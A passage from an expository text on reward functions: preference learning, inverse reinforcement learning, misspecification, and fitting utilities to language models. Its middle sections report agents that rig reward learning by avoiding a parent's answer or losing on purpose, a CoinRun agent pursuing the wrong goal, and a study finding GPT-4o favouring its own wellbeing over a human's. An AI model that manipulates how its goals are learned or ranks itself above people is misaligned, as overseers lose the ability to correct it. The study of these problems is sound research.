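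The obstacle in this case is the robot's lack of memory. If the state includes the colour of the last button, a reward of 1 for each match is enough. The counterexamples show that a goal may be impossible to express with one description of the state and easy with another.

Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) to state exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, histories have a utility function u. But a utility for a whole history is not yet a reward for each step. For that they need one more condition, which concerns how an initial step t combines with what follows. Take any two continuations A and B, and write tA for the step followed by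 A. There must be a discount γ for the step t such that the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B;
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A.

Setting their expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ gives u(tA) + γu(B) = u(tB) + γu(A), and hence

u(tA) − γu(A) = u(tB) − γu(B).

The difference is the same whatever comes after the step, so it depends only on t and can be written r(t). Then u(tA) = r(t) + γu(A), which is a reward for the step plus the discounted worth of the rest. Conversely, any agent that maximises such a sum satisfies the conditions. The discount may differ from step to step, so the result is slightly more general than the usual model with a single γ.

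The dispute is therefore about whether goals must meet these conditions. Some reasonable goals don't. A harbour authority might insist that no amount of cargo justifies any increase in the risk of a collision, and use cargo only to choose between equally safe plans. This violates the *continuity* condition, under which a small enough chance of a bad outcome is always worth accepting for some gain. Any finite reward allows such an exchange. With 1 point per crate and −1,000 per collision, the agent will accept an extra collision risk of 1 in 2,000 for one crate, because the expected loss is only half a point. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the acceptable risk to just under 1 in a million per crate but doesn't remove it. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a port that refused every such exchange would never let a ship leave, because every departure adds some risk of collision.

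## Learning a reward function from comparisons and demonstrations

If nobody can write down an adequate reward, engineers can try to estimate one from people's choices. They collect comparisons, in which someone says which of two results is better, or demonstrations, in which someone performs the task. To infer a reward from either kind of data, engineers have to assume how choices depend on payoffs, and a mistake in that assumption can do more harm than a shortage of data.

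### Rewards from comparisons

Most people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can score either one. The usual way to turn such judgements into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option y a reward r(y) and assumes that people choose y over y' with probability

P = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

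This is quantal response with two options and λ = 1. Solving for the gap between the rewards gives

r(y) − r(y') = log(P / (1 − P)).

| Choice rate | Implied gap | Gap if the rate is one point lower | Gap if the rate is one point higher | Standard error with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.89 | infinite | 1.01 |

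Small sampling errors near certainty therefore become large errors in the reward. If the true rate is 99%, there is a 37% chance that 100 comparisons all go the same way, and then no finite gap fits best. Engineers keep the gap finite by penalising large rewards or stopping the fit early. The order of the two options is still right, but the size of the gap matters when a program trades one improvement against another. The true gap, 4.60, outweighs four 75% preferences combined. If the fit puts the rate at 99.9%, the gap is 6.91 and outweighs six.

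The standard method, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. If y wins 75 of 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood of a gap d is 75 log σ(d) + 25 log σ(−d). Its slope is 75 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.75, so d ≈ 1.10. With language models, r is usually a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Training on each comparison adjusts the network to widen the gap between winner and loser, by more if the network had given that result a low probability. The network can then score responses that nobody has compared. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt affect the fit, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt doesn't change it, and rewards for different prompts are not comparable.

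The choice of pairs limits what the network can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A network trained on such data may learn format or when to refuse a request, but not subtle truthfulness.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse a common shortcut in which engineers take the winning responses from a "good" generator and the losing ones from a "bad" generator. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. Suppose the good generator uses bullet points in 60% of its responses, the bad one uses them in 20%, and they are otherwise alike. Responses with bullet points get a reward of log(0.6/0.2)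 = 1.10 and those without get log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, whether or not any reader cares about bullet points. So a good fit to the comparisons is not evidence that the reward matches what people want.

### Disagreement, cycles and noise

The model also assumes that one set of rewards describes everybody. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The fitted reward gap is log(60/40) = 0.41 in favour of short answers, the same as if every annotator had a mild preference for them. A program that maximises this reward writes only short answers.

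Pooled comparisons can hide disagreement altogether. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody ranks B last in the first group or A last in the second, so the best compromise differs, but the pairwise data are identical. Complete rankings would reveal the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that identifying the mixture of preferences in a varied population requires rankings of at least three responses.

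Preferences can also form a cycle, for instance when people judge one pair by accuracy and another by tone. Suppose 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A. No rewards can reproduce these rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The data collector can therefore determine the ranking unintentionally by including some pairs more often than others. With equal numbers of comparisons, all three answers get the same reward. If A and B appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, and predicts that 61% prefer C to B, although 75% actually prefer B to C.

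One way to handle cyclic preferences is to stop using a single reward. *Nash learning from human feedback* treats the choice of answers as a two-player game, in which each player offers an answer and wins if people prefer it to the other player's. In the example, the equilibrium is to offer A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and no other strategy beats this mix more than half the time.

Random inconsistency does less damage than disagreement or cycles because more data can average it out. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend from the noiseless experiment persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons. The noise came from the same model that the fit assumed, so the result does not show how well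 the method works when annotators are wrong in the same direction.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data the fit needs also depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the options. If annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the fit can't rank a poem against a recipe, however much data it has. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats rewards as random quantities and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

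### Rewards from demonstrations

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer estimates the demonstrator's policy, assumes a rule by which rewards produce policies, and searches for a reward that would have produced the estimated policy under that rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines the three usual rules. These rules lead to quite different conclusions about a cyclist who takes a quiet path to work on 90 days out of 100 and the main road on the other 10.

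Under *optimality*, the cyclist takes only the best available actions. An observer who sees both routes in use must conclude that they are equally good, and learns nothing from the 90 to 10 split. If the cyclist had always taken the path, the observer could conclude only that the path is at least as good as the road. A reward of zero for everything would also fit. An early remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule breaks ties, but nothing in the data supports it.

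Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the worth of taking action a and then behaving optimally. The observer can work backwards in four steps:

1. Count how often the cyclist takes each action in each state.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratios. Here β(Q(path) − Q(road)) = log 9 = 2.20.
3. Choose a level for the Q-values in each state, since the ratios determine only differences.
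4. Compute the reward from the Bellman equation, R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s', a')].

The freedom in step 3 is potential-based shaping. The data also don't determine how reward is split between possible next states or, if β is unknown, the scale of the reward. The observer can still rank all policies correctly in that environment.

Under *maximum causal entropy*, the cyclist maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus a bonus α·H at each step. H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness that is zero when the action is certain. The probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), where Q and V now include future bonuses. The bonus makes the cyclist favour places that offer more choices. If one road leads to a square with a single exit worth 10, and another to a square with eight exits worth 10 each, then with α = 1 and no discounting the second square is worth 10 +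 log 8 = 12.08, and the cyclist goes there eight times as often. A Boltzmann-rational cyclist would choose the two roads equally often. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will therefore wrongly conclude from the eight-to-one split that the cyclist gets more reward from the second square.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the slope of the maximum-entropy log-likelihood for each weight as the feature's total in the demonstrations minus the total the current model predicts. If drivers average 2 km of motorway and the model predicts 5 km, the fit lowers the weight on motorways, recomputes the routes and repeats until the totals match. The review warns that a learned reward can include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. If drivers avoid a bridge because it closes on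 weekdays and the model omits the closures, the learned reward will include a penalty for bridges. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same ambiguity in an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which also affect its behaviour in new conditions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the amount of computation by replacing the maximum-entropy calculation with standard tools, namely a classifier that predicts the demonstrator's actions and regressions that estimate the values. But if people don't behave as the model assumes, the estimated reward can differ from the one they act on, even if the estimation itself is perfect.

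### Resolving the ambiguity

Economists encountered this problem earlier in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who make repeated choices with the future in mind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that behaviour identifies rewards only up to shaping.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward becomes exactly identifiable if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Suppose that waiting earns nothing and leaves a person in the same state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Then Q(wait) = 0.9V, and the log probability of waiting is 0.9V − V = −0.1V. If the person waits half the time, V = 6.93. Repeating this calculation in every state fixes all the levels that step 3 left open. However, the data cannot show whether waiting is worth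 nothing, and if the person finds it tiresome, every other inferred reward will be wrong too.

Observing the same person in different environments is safer. In the bakery example, one could observe the person again once the nearer bakery is no longer the cheaper one. Earlier research had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments. The program first collects demonstrations from the expert in each available environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment where the expert's choices are most sensitive to the least certain parts of that estimate. After n rounds of demonstrations, the shortfall from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly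 in proportion to 1/n.

In experiments, this approach needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy rule. If the expert departs from that rule, the error increases by an amount proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

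### When the assumed behaviour is wrong

No simple rule describes human behaviour exactly, so an observer who infers rewards from behaviour needs to know which errors in the assumed rule are harmless. Let f be the rule the observer assumes and g the rule people actually follow. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R is equivalent to R*. They also require that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the two rules differ. "Equivalent" can mean that the rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies identically.

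| Assumed rule | Actual behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Actual behaviour that still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None other than the assumed one | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent | Boltzmann rationality with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different α |

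Violating the Boltzmann assumption does the least harm. A cyclist might choose the better route 60% of the time when tired and 95% of the time when alert, regardless of how much is at stake. The learned reward would then have the wrong differences in reward between routes but would still favour the best route everywhere. This may not hold for a person who regularly prefers a worse action, such as a smoker trying to quit.

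All three rules also need a discount rate and a model of the environment, and none is robust to an error in either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a reward with nearly correct optimal policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They replaced equivalence with a distance between rewards, called STARC, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can still be almost 0.5 away from the true reward, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

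Suppose a person can collect 5 at once or take a two-step route, and their choices show that the two-step route is worth 4.5 to them. Their discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits the observer's model assigns 95.5 to the first step and −100 to the second, since 95.5 − 0.91 × 100 = 4.5. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards make the two-step route worth 95.5 − 90 = 5.5, so a program that maximises them wrongly takes that route. The two rewards combine to 4.5 only at a discount factor of 0.91, and larger rewards produce a larger error. Rewards of 914.5 and −1,000 also fit the observer's model, but with the correct discount factor they make the route appear to be worth 14.5.

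An observer who is wrong about the environment can also learn the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. Suppose the walker loses 1 for landing straight right and gains 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so the walker keeps stepping right. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery concludes that the walker likes moving straight right. On a grid that isn't slippery, a program with the learned reward would move straight right, which the walker dislikes.

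These worst-case results depend on rewards that an observer may be able to rule out. Someone who knows that no step gains or loses more than 10 can rule out rewards of 95.5 and −100. The error of 0.01 in the discount factor then changes the value of the two-step route by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem, provided the true one is among those that remain. Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size is not enough, because nearly all of that size can come from rewards that offset each other and don't affect behaviour.

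Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the learned reward and that more accurate models reduced those errors. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person had, a mistake that can be catastrophic. For example, an observer might infer that someone loves soup when their canteen served nothing else.

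### Separating preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both a person's reward and their rule of behaviour from behaviour alone, even knowing what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a *planner* that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

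Take a chess player who loses most games. The player may want to win and play badly. But the same moves also fit several other descriptions:

- The player wants nothing and follows a fixed list of moves.
- The player's only wish is to make exactly these moves, and succeeds perfectly.
- The player wants to lose and is bad at pursuing that goal in exactly the way that a would-be winner is bad at winning.

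The last description replaces (p, R) with (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same but the preferences are reversed.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short extra program can turn any account of the behaviour into the fixed list or into the wish to make exactly these moves, so both are almost as short as the shortest possible account. Reversing both signs also adds almost nothing to the length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would consider reasonable is longer, because it must record the exact size of every bias in every situation. They support this with examples such as the *anchoring* effect, in which an irrelevant number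 changes how much people will pay for goods.

Critics have concentrated on the conjecture. They argue that the reasonable description may be long, but so is any program that reproduces human behaviour. If people behave as they do because they pursue their preferences imperfectly, the shortest program may be the one that describes those preferences and imperfections. The fixed list would then be slightly longer, because it would have to include that program plus something more. Critics also object that the same argument would apply to physics. One could describe the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists prefer simple laws and do well.

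*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, responds to the comparison with physics. Choosing between two physical theories that always make the same predictions has no practical consequences. The two accounts of the chess player also make the same predictions, but under one a helper should teach the player better openings, and under the other the helper should make sure the player loses.

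The critics have a good case against the claim that reasonable descriptions must be longer than degenerate ones, but the reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A planner that minimises the negated reward takes about as much code as one that maximises the reward, so which version is shorter may depend on the programming language. Ruling out the reversed pair takes very little information, such as the assumption that people get what they want more often than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this assumption *normative* because it comes from a judgement about what counts as rational, not from the behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption. If annotators always picked the answer they liked less, the learned reward would fit their choices perfectly but have the wrong sign.

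### Learning a reward while maximising it

Engineers usually finish estimating a reward before they train a program to maximise it. If the program instead learns the reward while maximising it, its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor.

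If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose the easier goal by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet under either goal, held fixed, asking the father would have given more reward.

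A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the right reward and the agent's actions can only reveal it. This holds if the child is unsure what the parents think but knows that they agree. Uninfluenceable processes are never riggable, but the agent can still manipulate some processes that can't be rigged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected reward function is unchanged. The program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

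Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side, with the father nearer. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared two agents. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard, while the *counterfactual* agent pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

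| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | True score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as told | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

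The second row is the most troubling. The standard agent gives each career a weight of one half until it asks, so it values the money at 5. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking because hearing that answer would make the money worthless to it.

The counterfactual agent has no reason to avoid or steer the answers, because its goal depends on what would have happened under a fixed plan, not on what it does. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can write its own note but gains nothing by doing so. Designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The method also conflicts with the common safety measure of letting people correct the reward while the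 agent is running, because a process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable.

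## Finding out what payoffs a trained agent acts on

An agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn to pursue something other than what the function rewards. The bicycle program, for example, learned to head north instead of towards the goal. The difference shows only when the agent faces a situation unlike those in its training.

### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In these levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past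 the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

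The reward function was correct, but on the training levels an agent would have behaved the same whether its goal was to reach the coin, reach the end wall or go right. Langosco and colleagues separated the last two goals by building a wall that the agent could walk through. An agent seeking the wall would have stopped there or come back to it, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

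They also examined the agent's *critic*, the part of the program that estimates the value function. Its estimates were highest beside the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall.

An agent may perform badly in a new environment because it learned the wrong goal or because it is unable to act competently there. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compared how well a set of possible goals and a set of fixed rules without goals explained an agent's path on a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

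More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, the agent needed much more variety before it stopped heading for the usual corner. In each case, the designers also had to know which two goals to separate.

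### Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

The CoinRun agent did not go to the coin in its new position, as would be expected of an agent that maximises its reward. The argument for viewing trained agents this way is that training keeps changing an agent in ways that raise its reward, so a well-trained agent should seek reward wherever it is.

The other view is that reward only shapes behaviour. The CoinRun training algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The reward affects only the direction and size of these changes. The agent's input is the screen, not the reward, and it keeps acting the same way after training ends, when nobody computes a reward. During training, running right led to the reward as reliably as approaching the coin did, so both tendencies were strengthened.

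The boat's circling for points fits either view, because circling earned reward during training. CoinRun favours the second view, but that view alone doesn't predict which of the strengthened tendencies will prevail. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier to recognise than the intended one or that are rewarded more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love. The first view predicts behaviour well when training has been varied enough, as it was for the agents that saw coins in many places. The reward function is therefore a reasonable guide to behaviour in situations like those in training, but in other situations someone has to test the agent.

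### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can't test everything a language model might value by moving a coin, but they can ask it to choose. The usual procedure is:

1. Describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and require the model to answer with one letter. Repeat this several times in both orders.
2. Fit a random-utility model to the answers, so that each outcome gets a number.
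3. Check how well the numbers predict choices left out of the fit.
4. Look for cycles in the choices.
5. Compare the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes.
6. Repeat the questions in other words and see whether the numbers change.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Their random-utility model treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

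P = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has a mean of 1, a kayak a mean of 0, and both a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the horse 92% of the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this one lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so the program concentrated on pairs with similar means and few earlier comparisons.

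A single utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Cycles occurred in under 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, whereas deciding each pair by coin toss would produce them in 25%. In larger models, the utilities of lotteries were also closer to the average utilities of their prizes. An agent could maximise expected utility perfectly and still fail this last test, because the fit estimates the size of a utility gap from how consistently the model chooses, not from its attitude to risk. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels.

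The best-known results are *exchange rates* between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They also found that GPT-4o assigned higher utility to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American.

Small errors in utility can cause large errors in exchange rates. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With a = 0.2 and Δb = 0.46, the rate is 10 to 1. Halving Δb reduces it to about 3 to 1. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked which of two observations about the world the model would prefer without stating that choosing one prevents the other. An answer could therefore reflect which news the model prefers rather than whom it would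 save.

### Changing the wording, the order and the options

Some of a model's choices can change with the phrasing even when the correlation across phrasings is high. Almost any wording will show a large gap between a kayak and an asteroid strike, and gaps like that keep the correlation high even if the model's choice between a kayak and a horse changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey data.

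The order of the options also affects pairwise choices. When the options are close, some models keep picking "A", whichever outcome is labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, so they average the answers from both orders, which counts such a pair as an even split. Their utilities predicted new choices better with this averaging than without it.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the effect of being listed first separately and remove it. The two treatments can give quite different utilities. Suppose that x is better than y by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale and that being listed first adds 3. The model then picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a utility gap of only 0.2.

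Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. Someone who always calls heads may not care how the coin lands. When Khan and colleagues repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* study with an option to express indifference, its main findings did not replicate, and GPT-4o valued the lives equally.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of offering neutral answers to 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", 48% to 100% of their abstract answers were neutral, depending on the model. Excluding those answers often made the abstract ranking better at predicting forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about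 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also offered neutral options, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices were left.

In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "prefer not to answer" option rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. An "equal" option may have a different effect, because it lets the model give a substantive answer instead of declining the question. *Social Priors* (2026) lets models choose one of several tasks or none, and sets the utility of opting out to zero. A negative utility then means that the model would rather skip the task, while forced choices show only that it would rather do a different one.

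### Several rankings in one model

In random-utility models, inconsistent answers come from noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open language models, with questions about cities, isotopes, jokes and moral dilemmas. If every option has the same kind of noise, and a language model picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. All seven broke this rule more than chance allows, even with the prompt and the order of options fixed.

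The rule does not hold in the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x and y have means of 1 and 0.9 and almost no noise, while z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts that an agent will almost always choose x over y, but will choose x over z only 84% of the time. No choice of variances can produce a cycle in the majority choices, but Chawla and colleagues found cycles too. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

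Such cycles can arise if a model has several consistent rankings and switches between them, much as a group of voters can produce a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. In the moral dilemmas, describing gpt-oss-20b's choices took the equivalent of about four rankings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's took only one. This matters because a user gets one answer at a time, and that answer may come from a ranking that isn't visible in the average.

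### Budgets and portfolios

Economists also test whether choices made under a budget are consistent. Suppose a shopper has €10. On Monday apples cost €1 and pears €2, and the shopper buys five pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys five apples. On each day, the other day's purchase would have cost only €5. The shopper apparently prefers the pears to the apples and the apples to the pears, which no utility function that values more fruit can explain. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out such patterns, including cycles among three or more purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Sydney Afriat (1967) with proving that a finite set of budget choices satisfies the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function would produce them.

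The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the violations are. To calculate it, one multiplies every budget by the same fraction before comparing purchases. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradictions. The shopper scores 0.5, and a perfectly consistent one scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people in comparable experiments.

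That experiment involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A high score also reveals little about the model's preferences, because a simple rule such as spending half the budget on each good gets a perfect score. *Revealed Rationality* cites a later study in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. The survey also finds that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

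Portfolio choices let researchers check a model's answers against stated returns and risks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices such as one between a 5% expected return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% expected return with a standard deviation of 20%, and required a one-letter answer. A language model picks each letter with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the score it computes for that letter and τ is a noise setting called *temperature*. This is quantal response with λ = 1/τ. In open models, researchers can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from choices.

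The models rejected portfolios that were worse in both return and risk, and they ranked the rest with almost perfect consistency. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees. In a common formula, a portfolio's value is its mean return minus r/2 times its variance, where r is the degree of risk aversion. Of the two portfolios above, a model with r below about 4.7 picks the riskier one and a model with a higher r picks the safer one, so the investment can depend on which model is used.

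The strength of preference was less stable. Moving an option to another position could change its score, and so could adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one already there. This rarely matters when one option is much better, but it can reverse a close choice. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to act with a chosen degree of risk aversion, and it matched the target closely. Someone who delegates investments can therefore specify the model's risk aversion and test the result, rather than accept its original attitude to risk.

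### Payoff matrices with different numbers

Experiments with explicit games can test whether a model responds to payoffs as game theory requires. For example, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change how a model plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scaling substantially changed how often five widely used commercial models cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the size of the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

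This doesn't mean that the models ignored the payoffs. A quantal-response player with a fixed λ also responds to scale. If λ = 1 and two actions differ in payoff by 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time. That falls to 52% if the payoffs are a tenth as large, and rises to almost 100% if they are ten times as large. The numbers may also represent something other than utilities. If they are years in prison, multiplying them by ten raises the stakes, and people also cooperate differently when stakes change.

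A model that misreads the payoffs is a more serious problem. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the payoffs were penalties that players should minimize, multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. With Vietnamese prompts and the 0.1 multiplier, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximize its penalties, which no positive value of λ can explain.

In repeated games, the level of cooperation alone is not a good test of what payoffs an agent acts on, because a player seeking a high total may cooperate now to encourage cooperation later. Changing the cover story is harder to interpret than changing the scale. If a game about two firms becomes one about two prisoners, a model may reasonably give weight to loyalty or honesty, which are not in the payoff matrix. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* makes this objection to most tests of sensitivity, and multiplies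 the payoffs instead because doing so adds nothing to the game.

### From choices to goals

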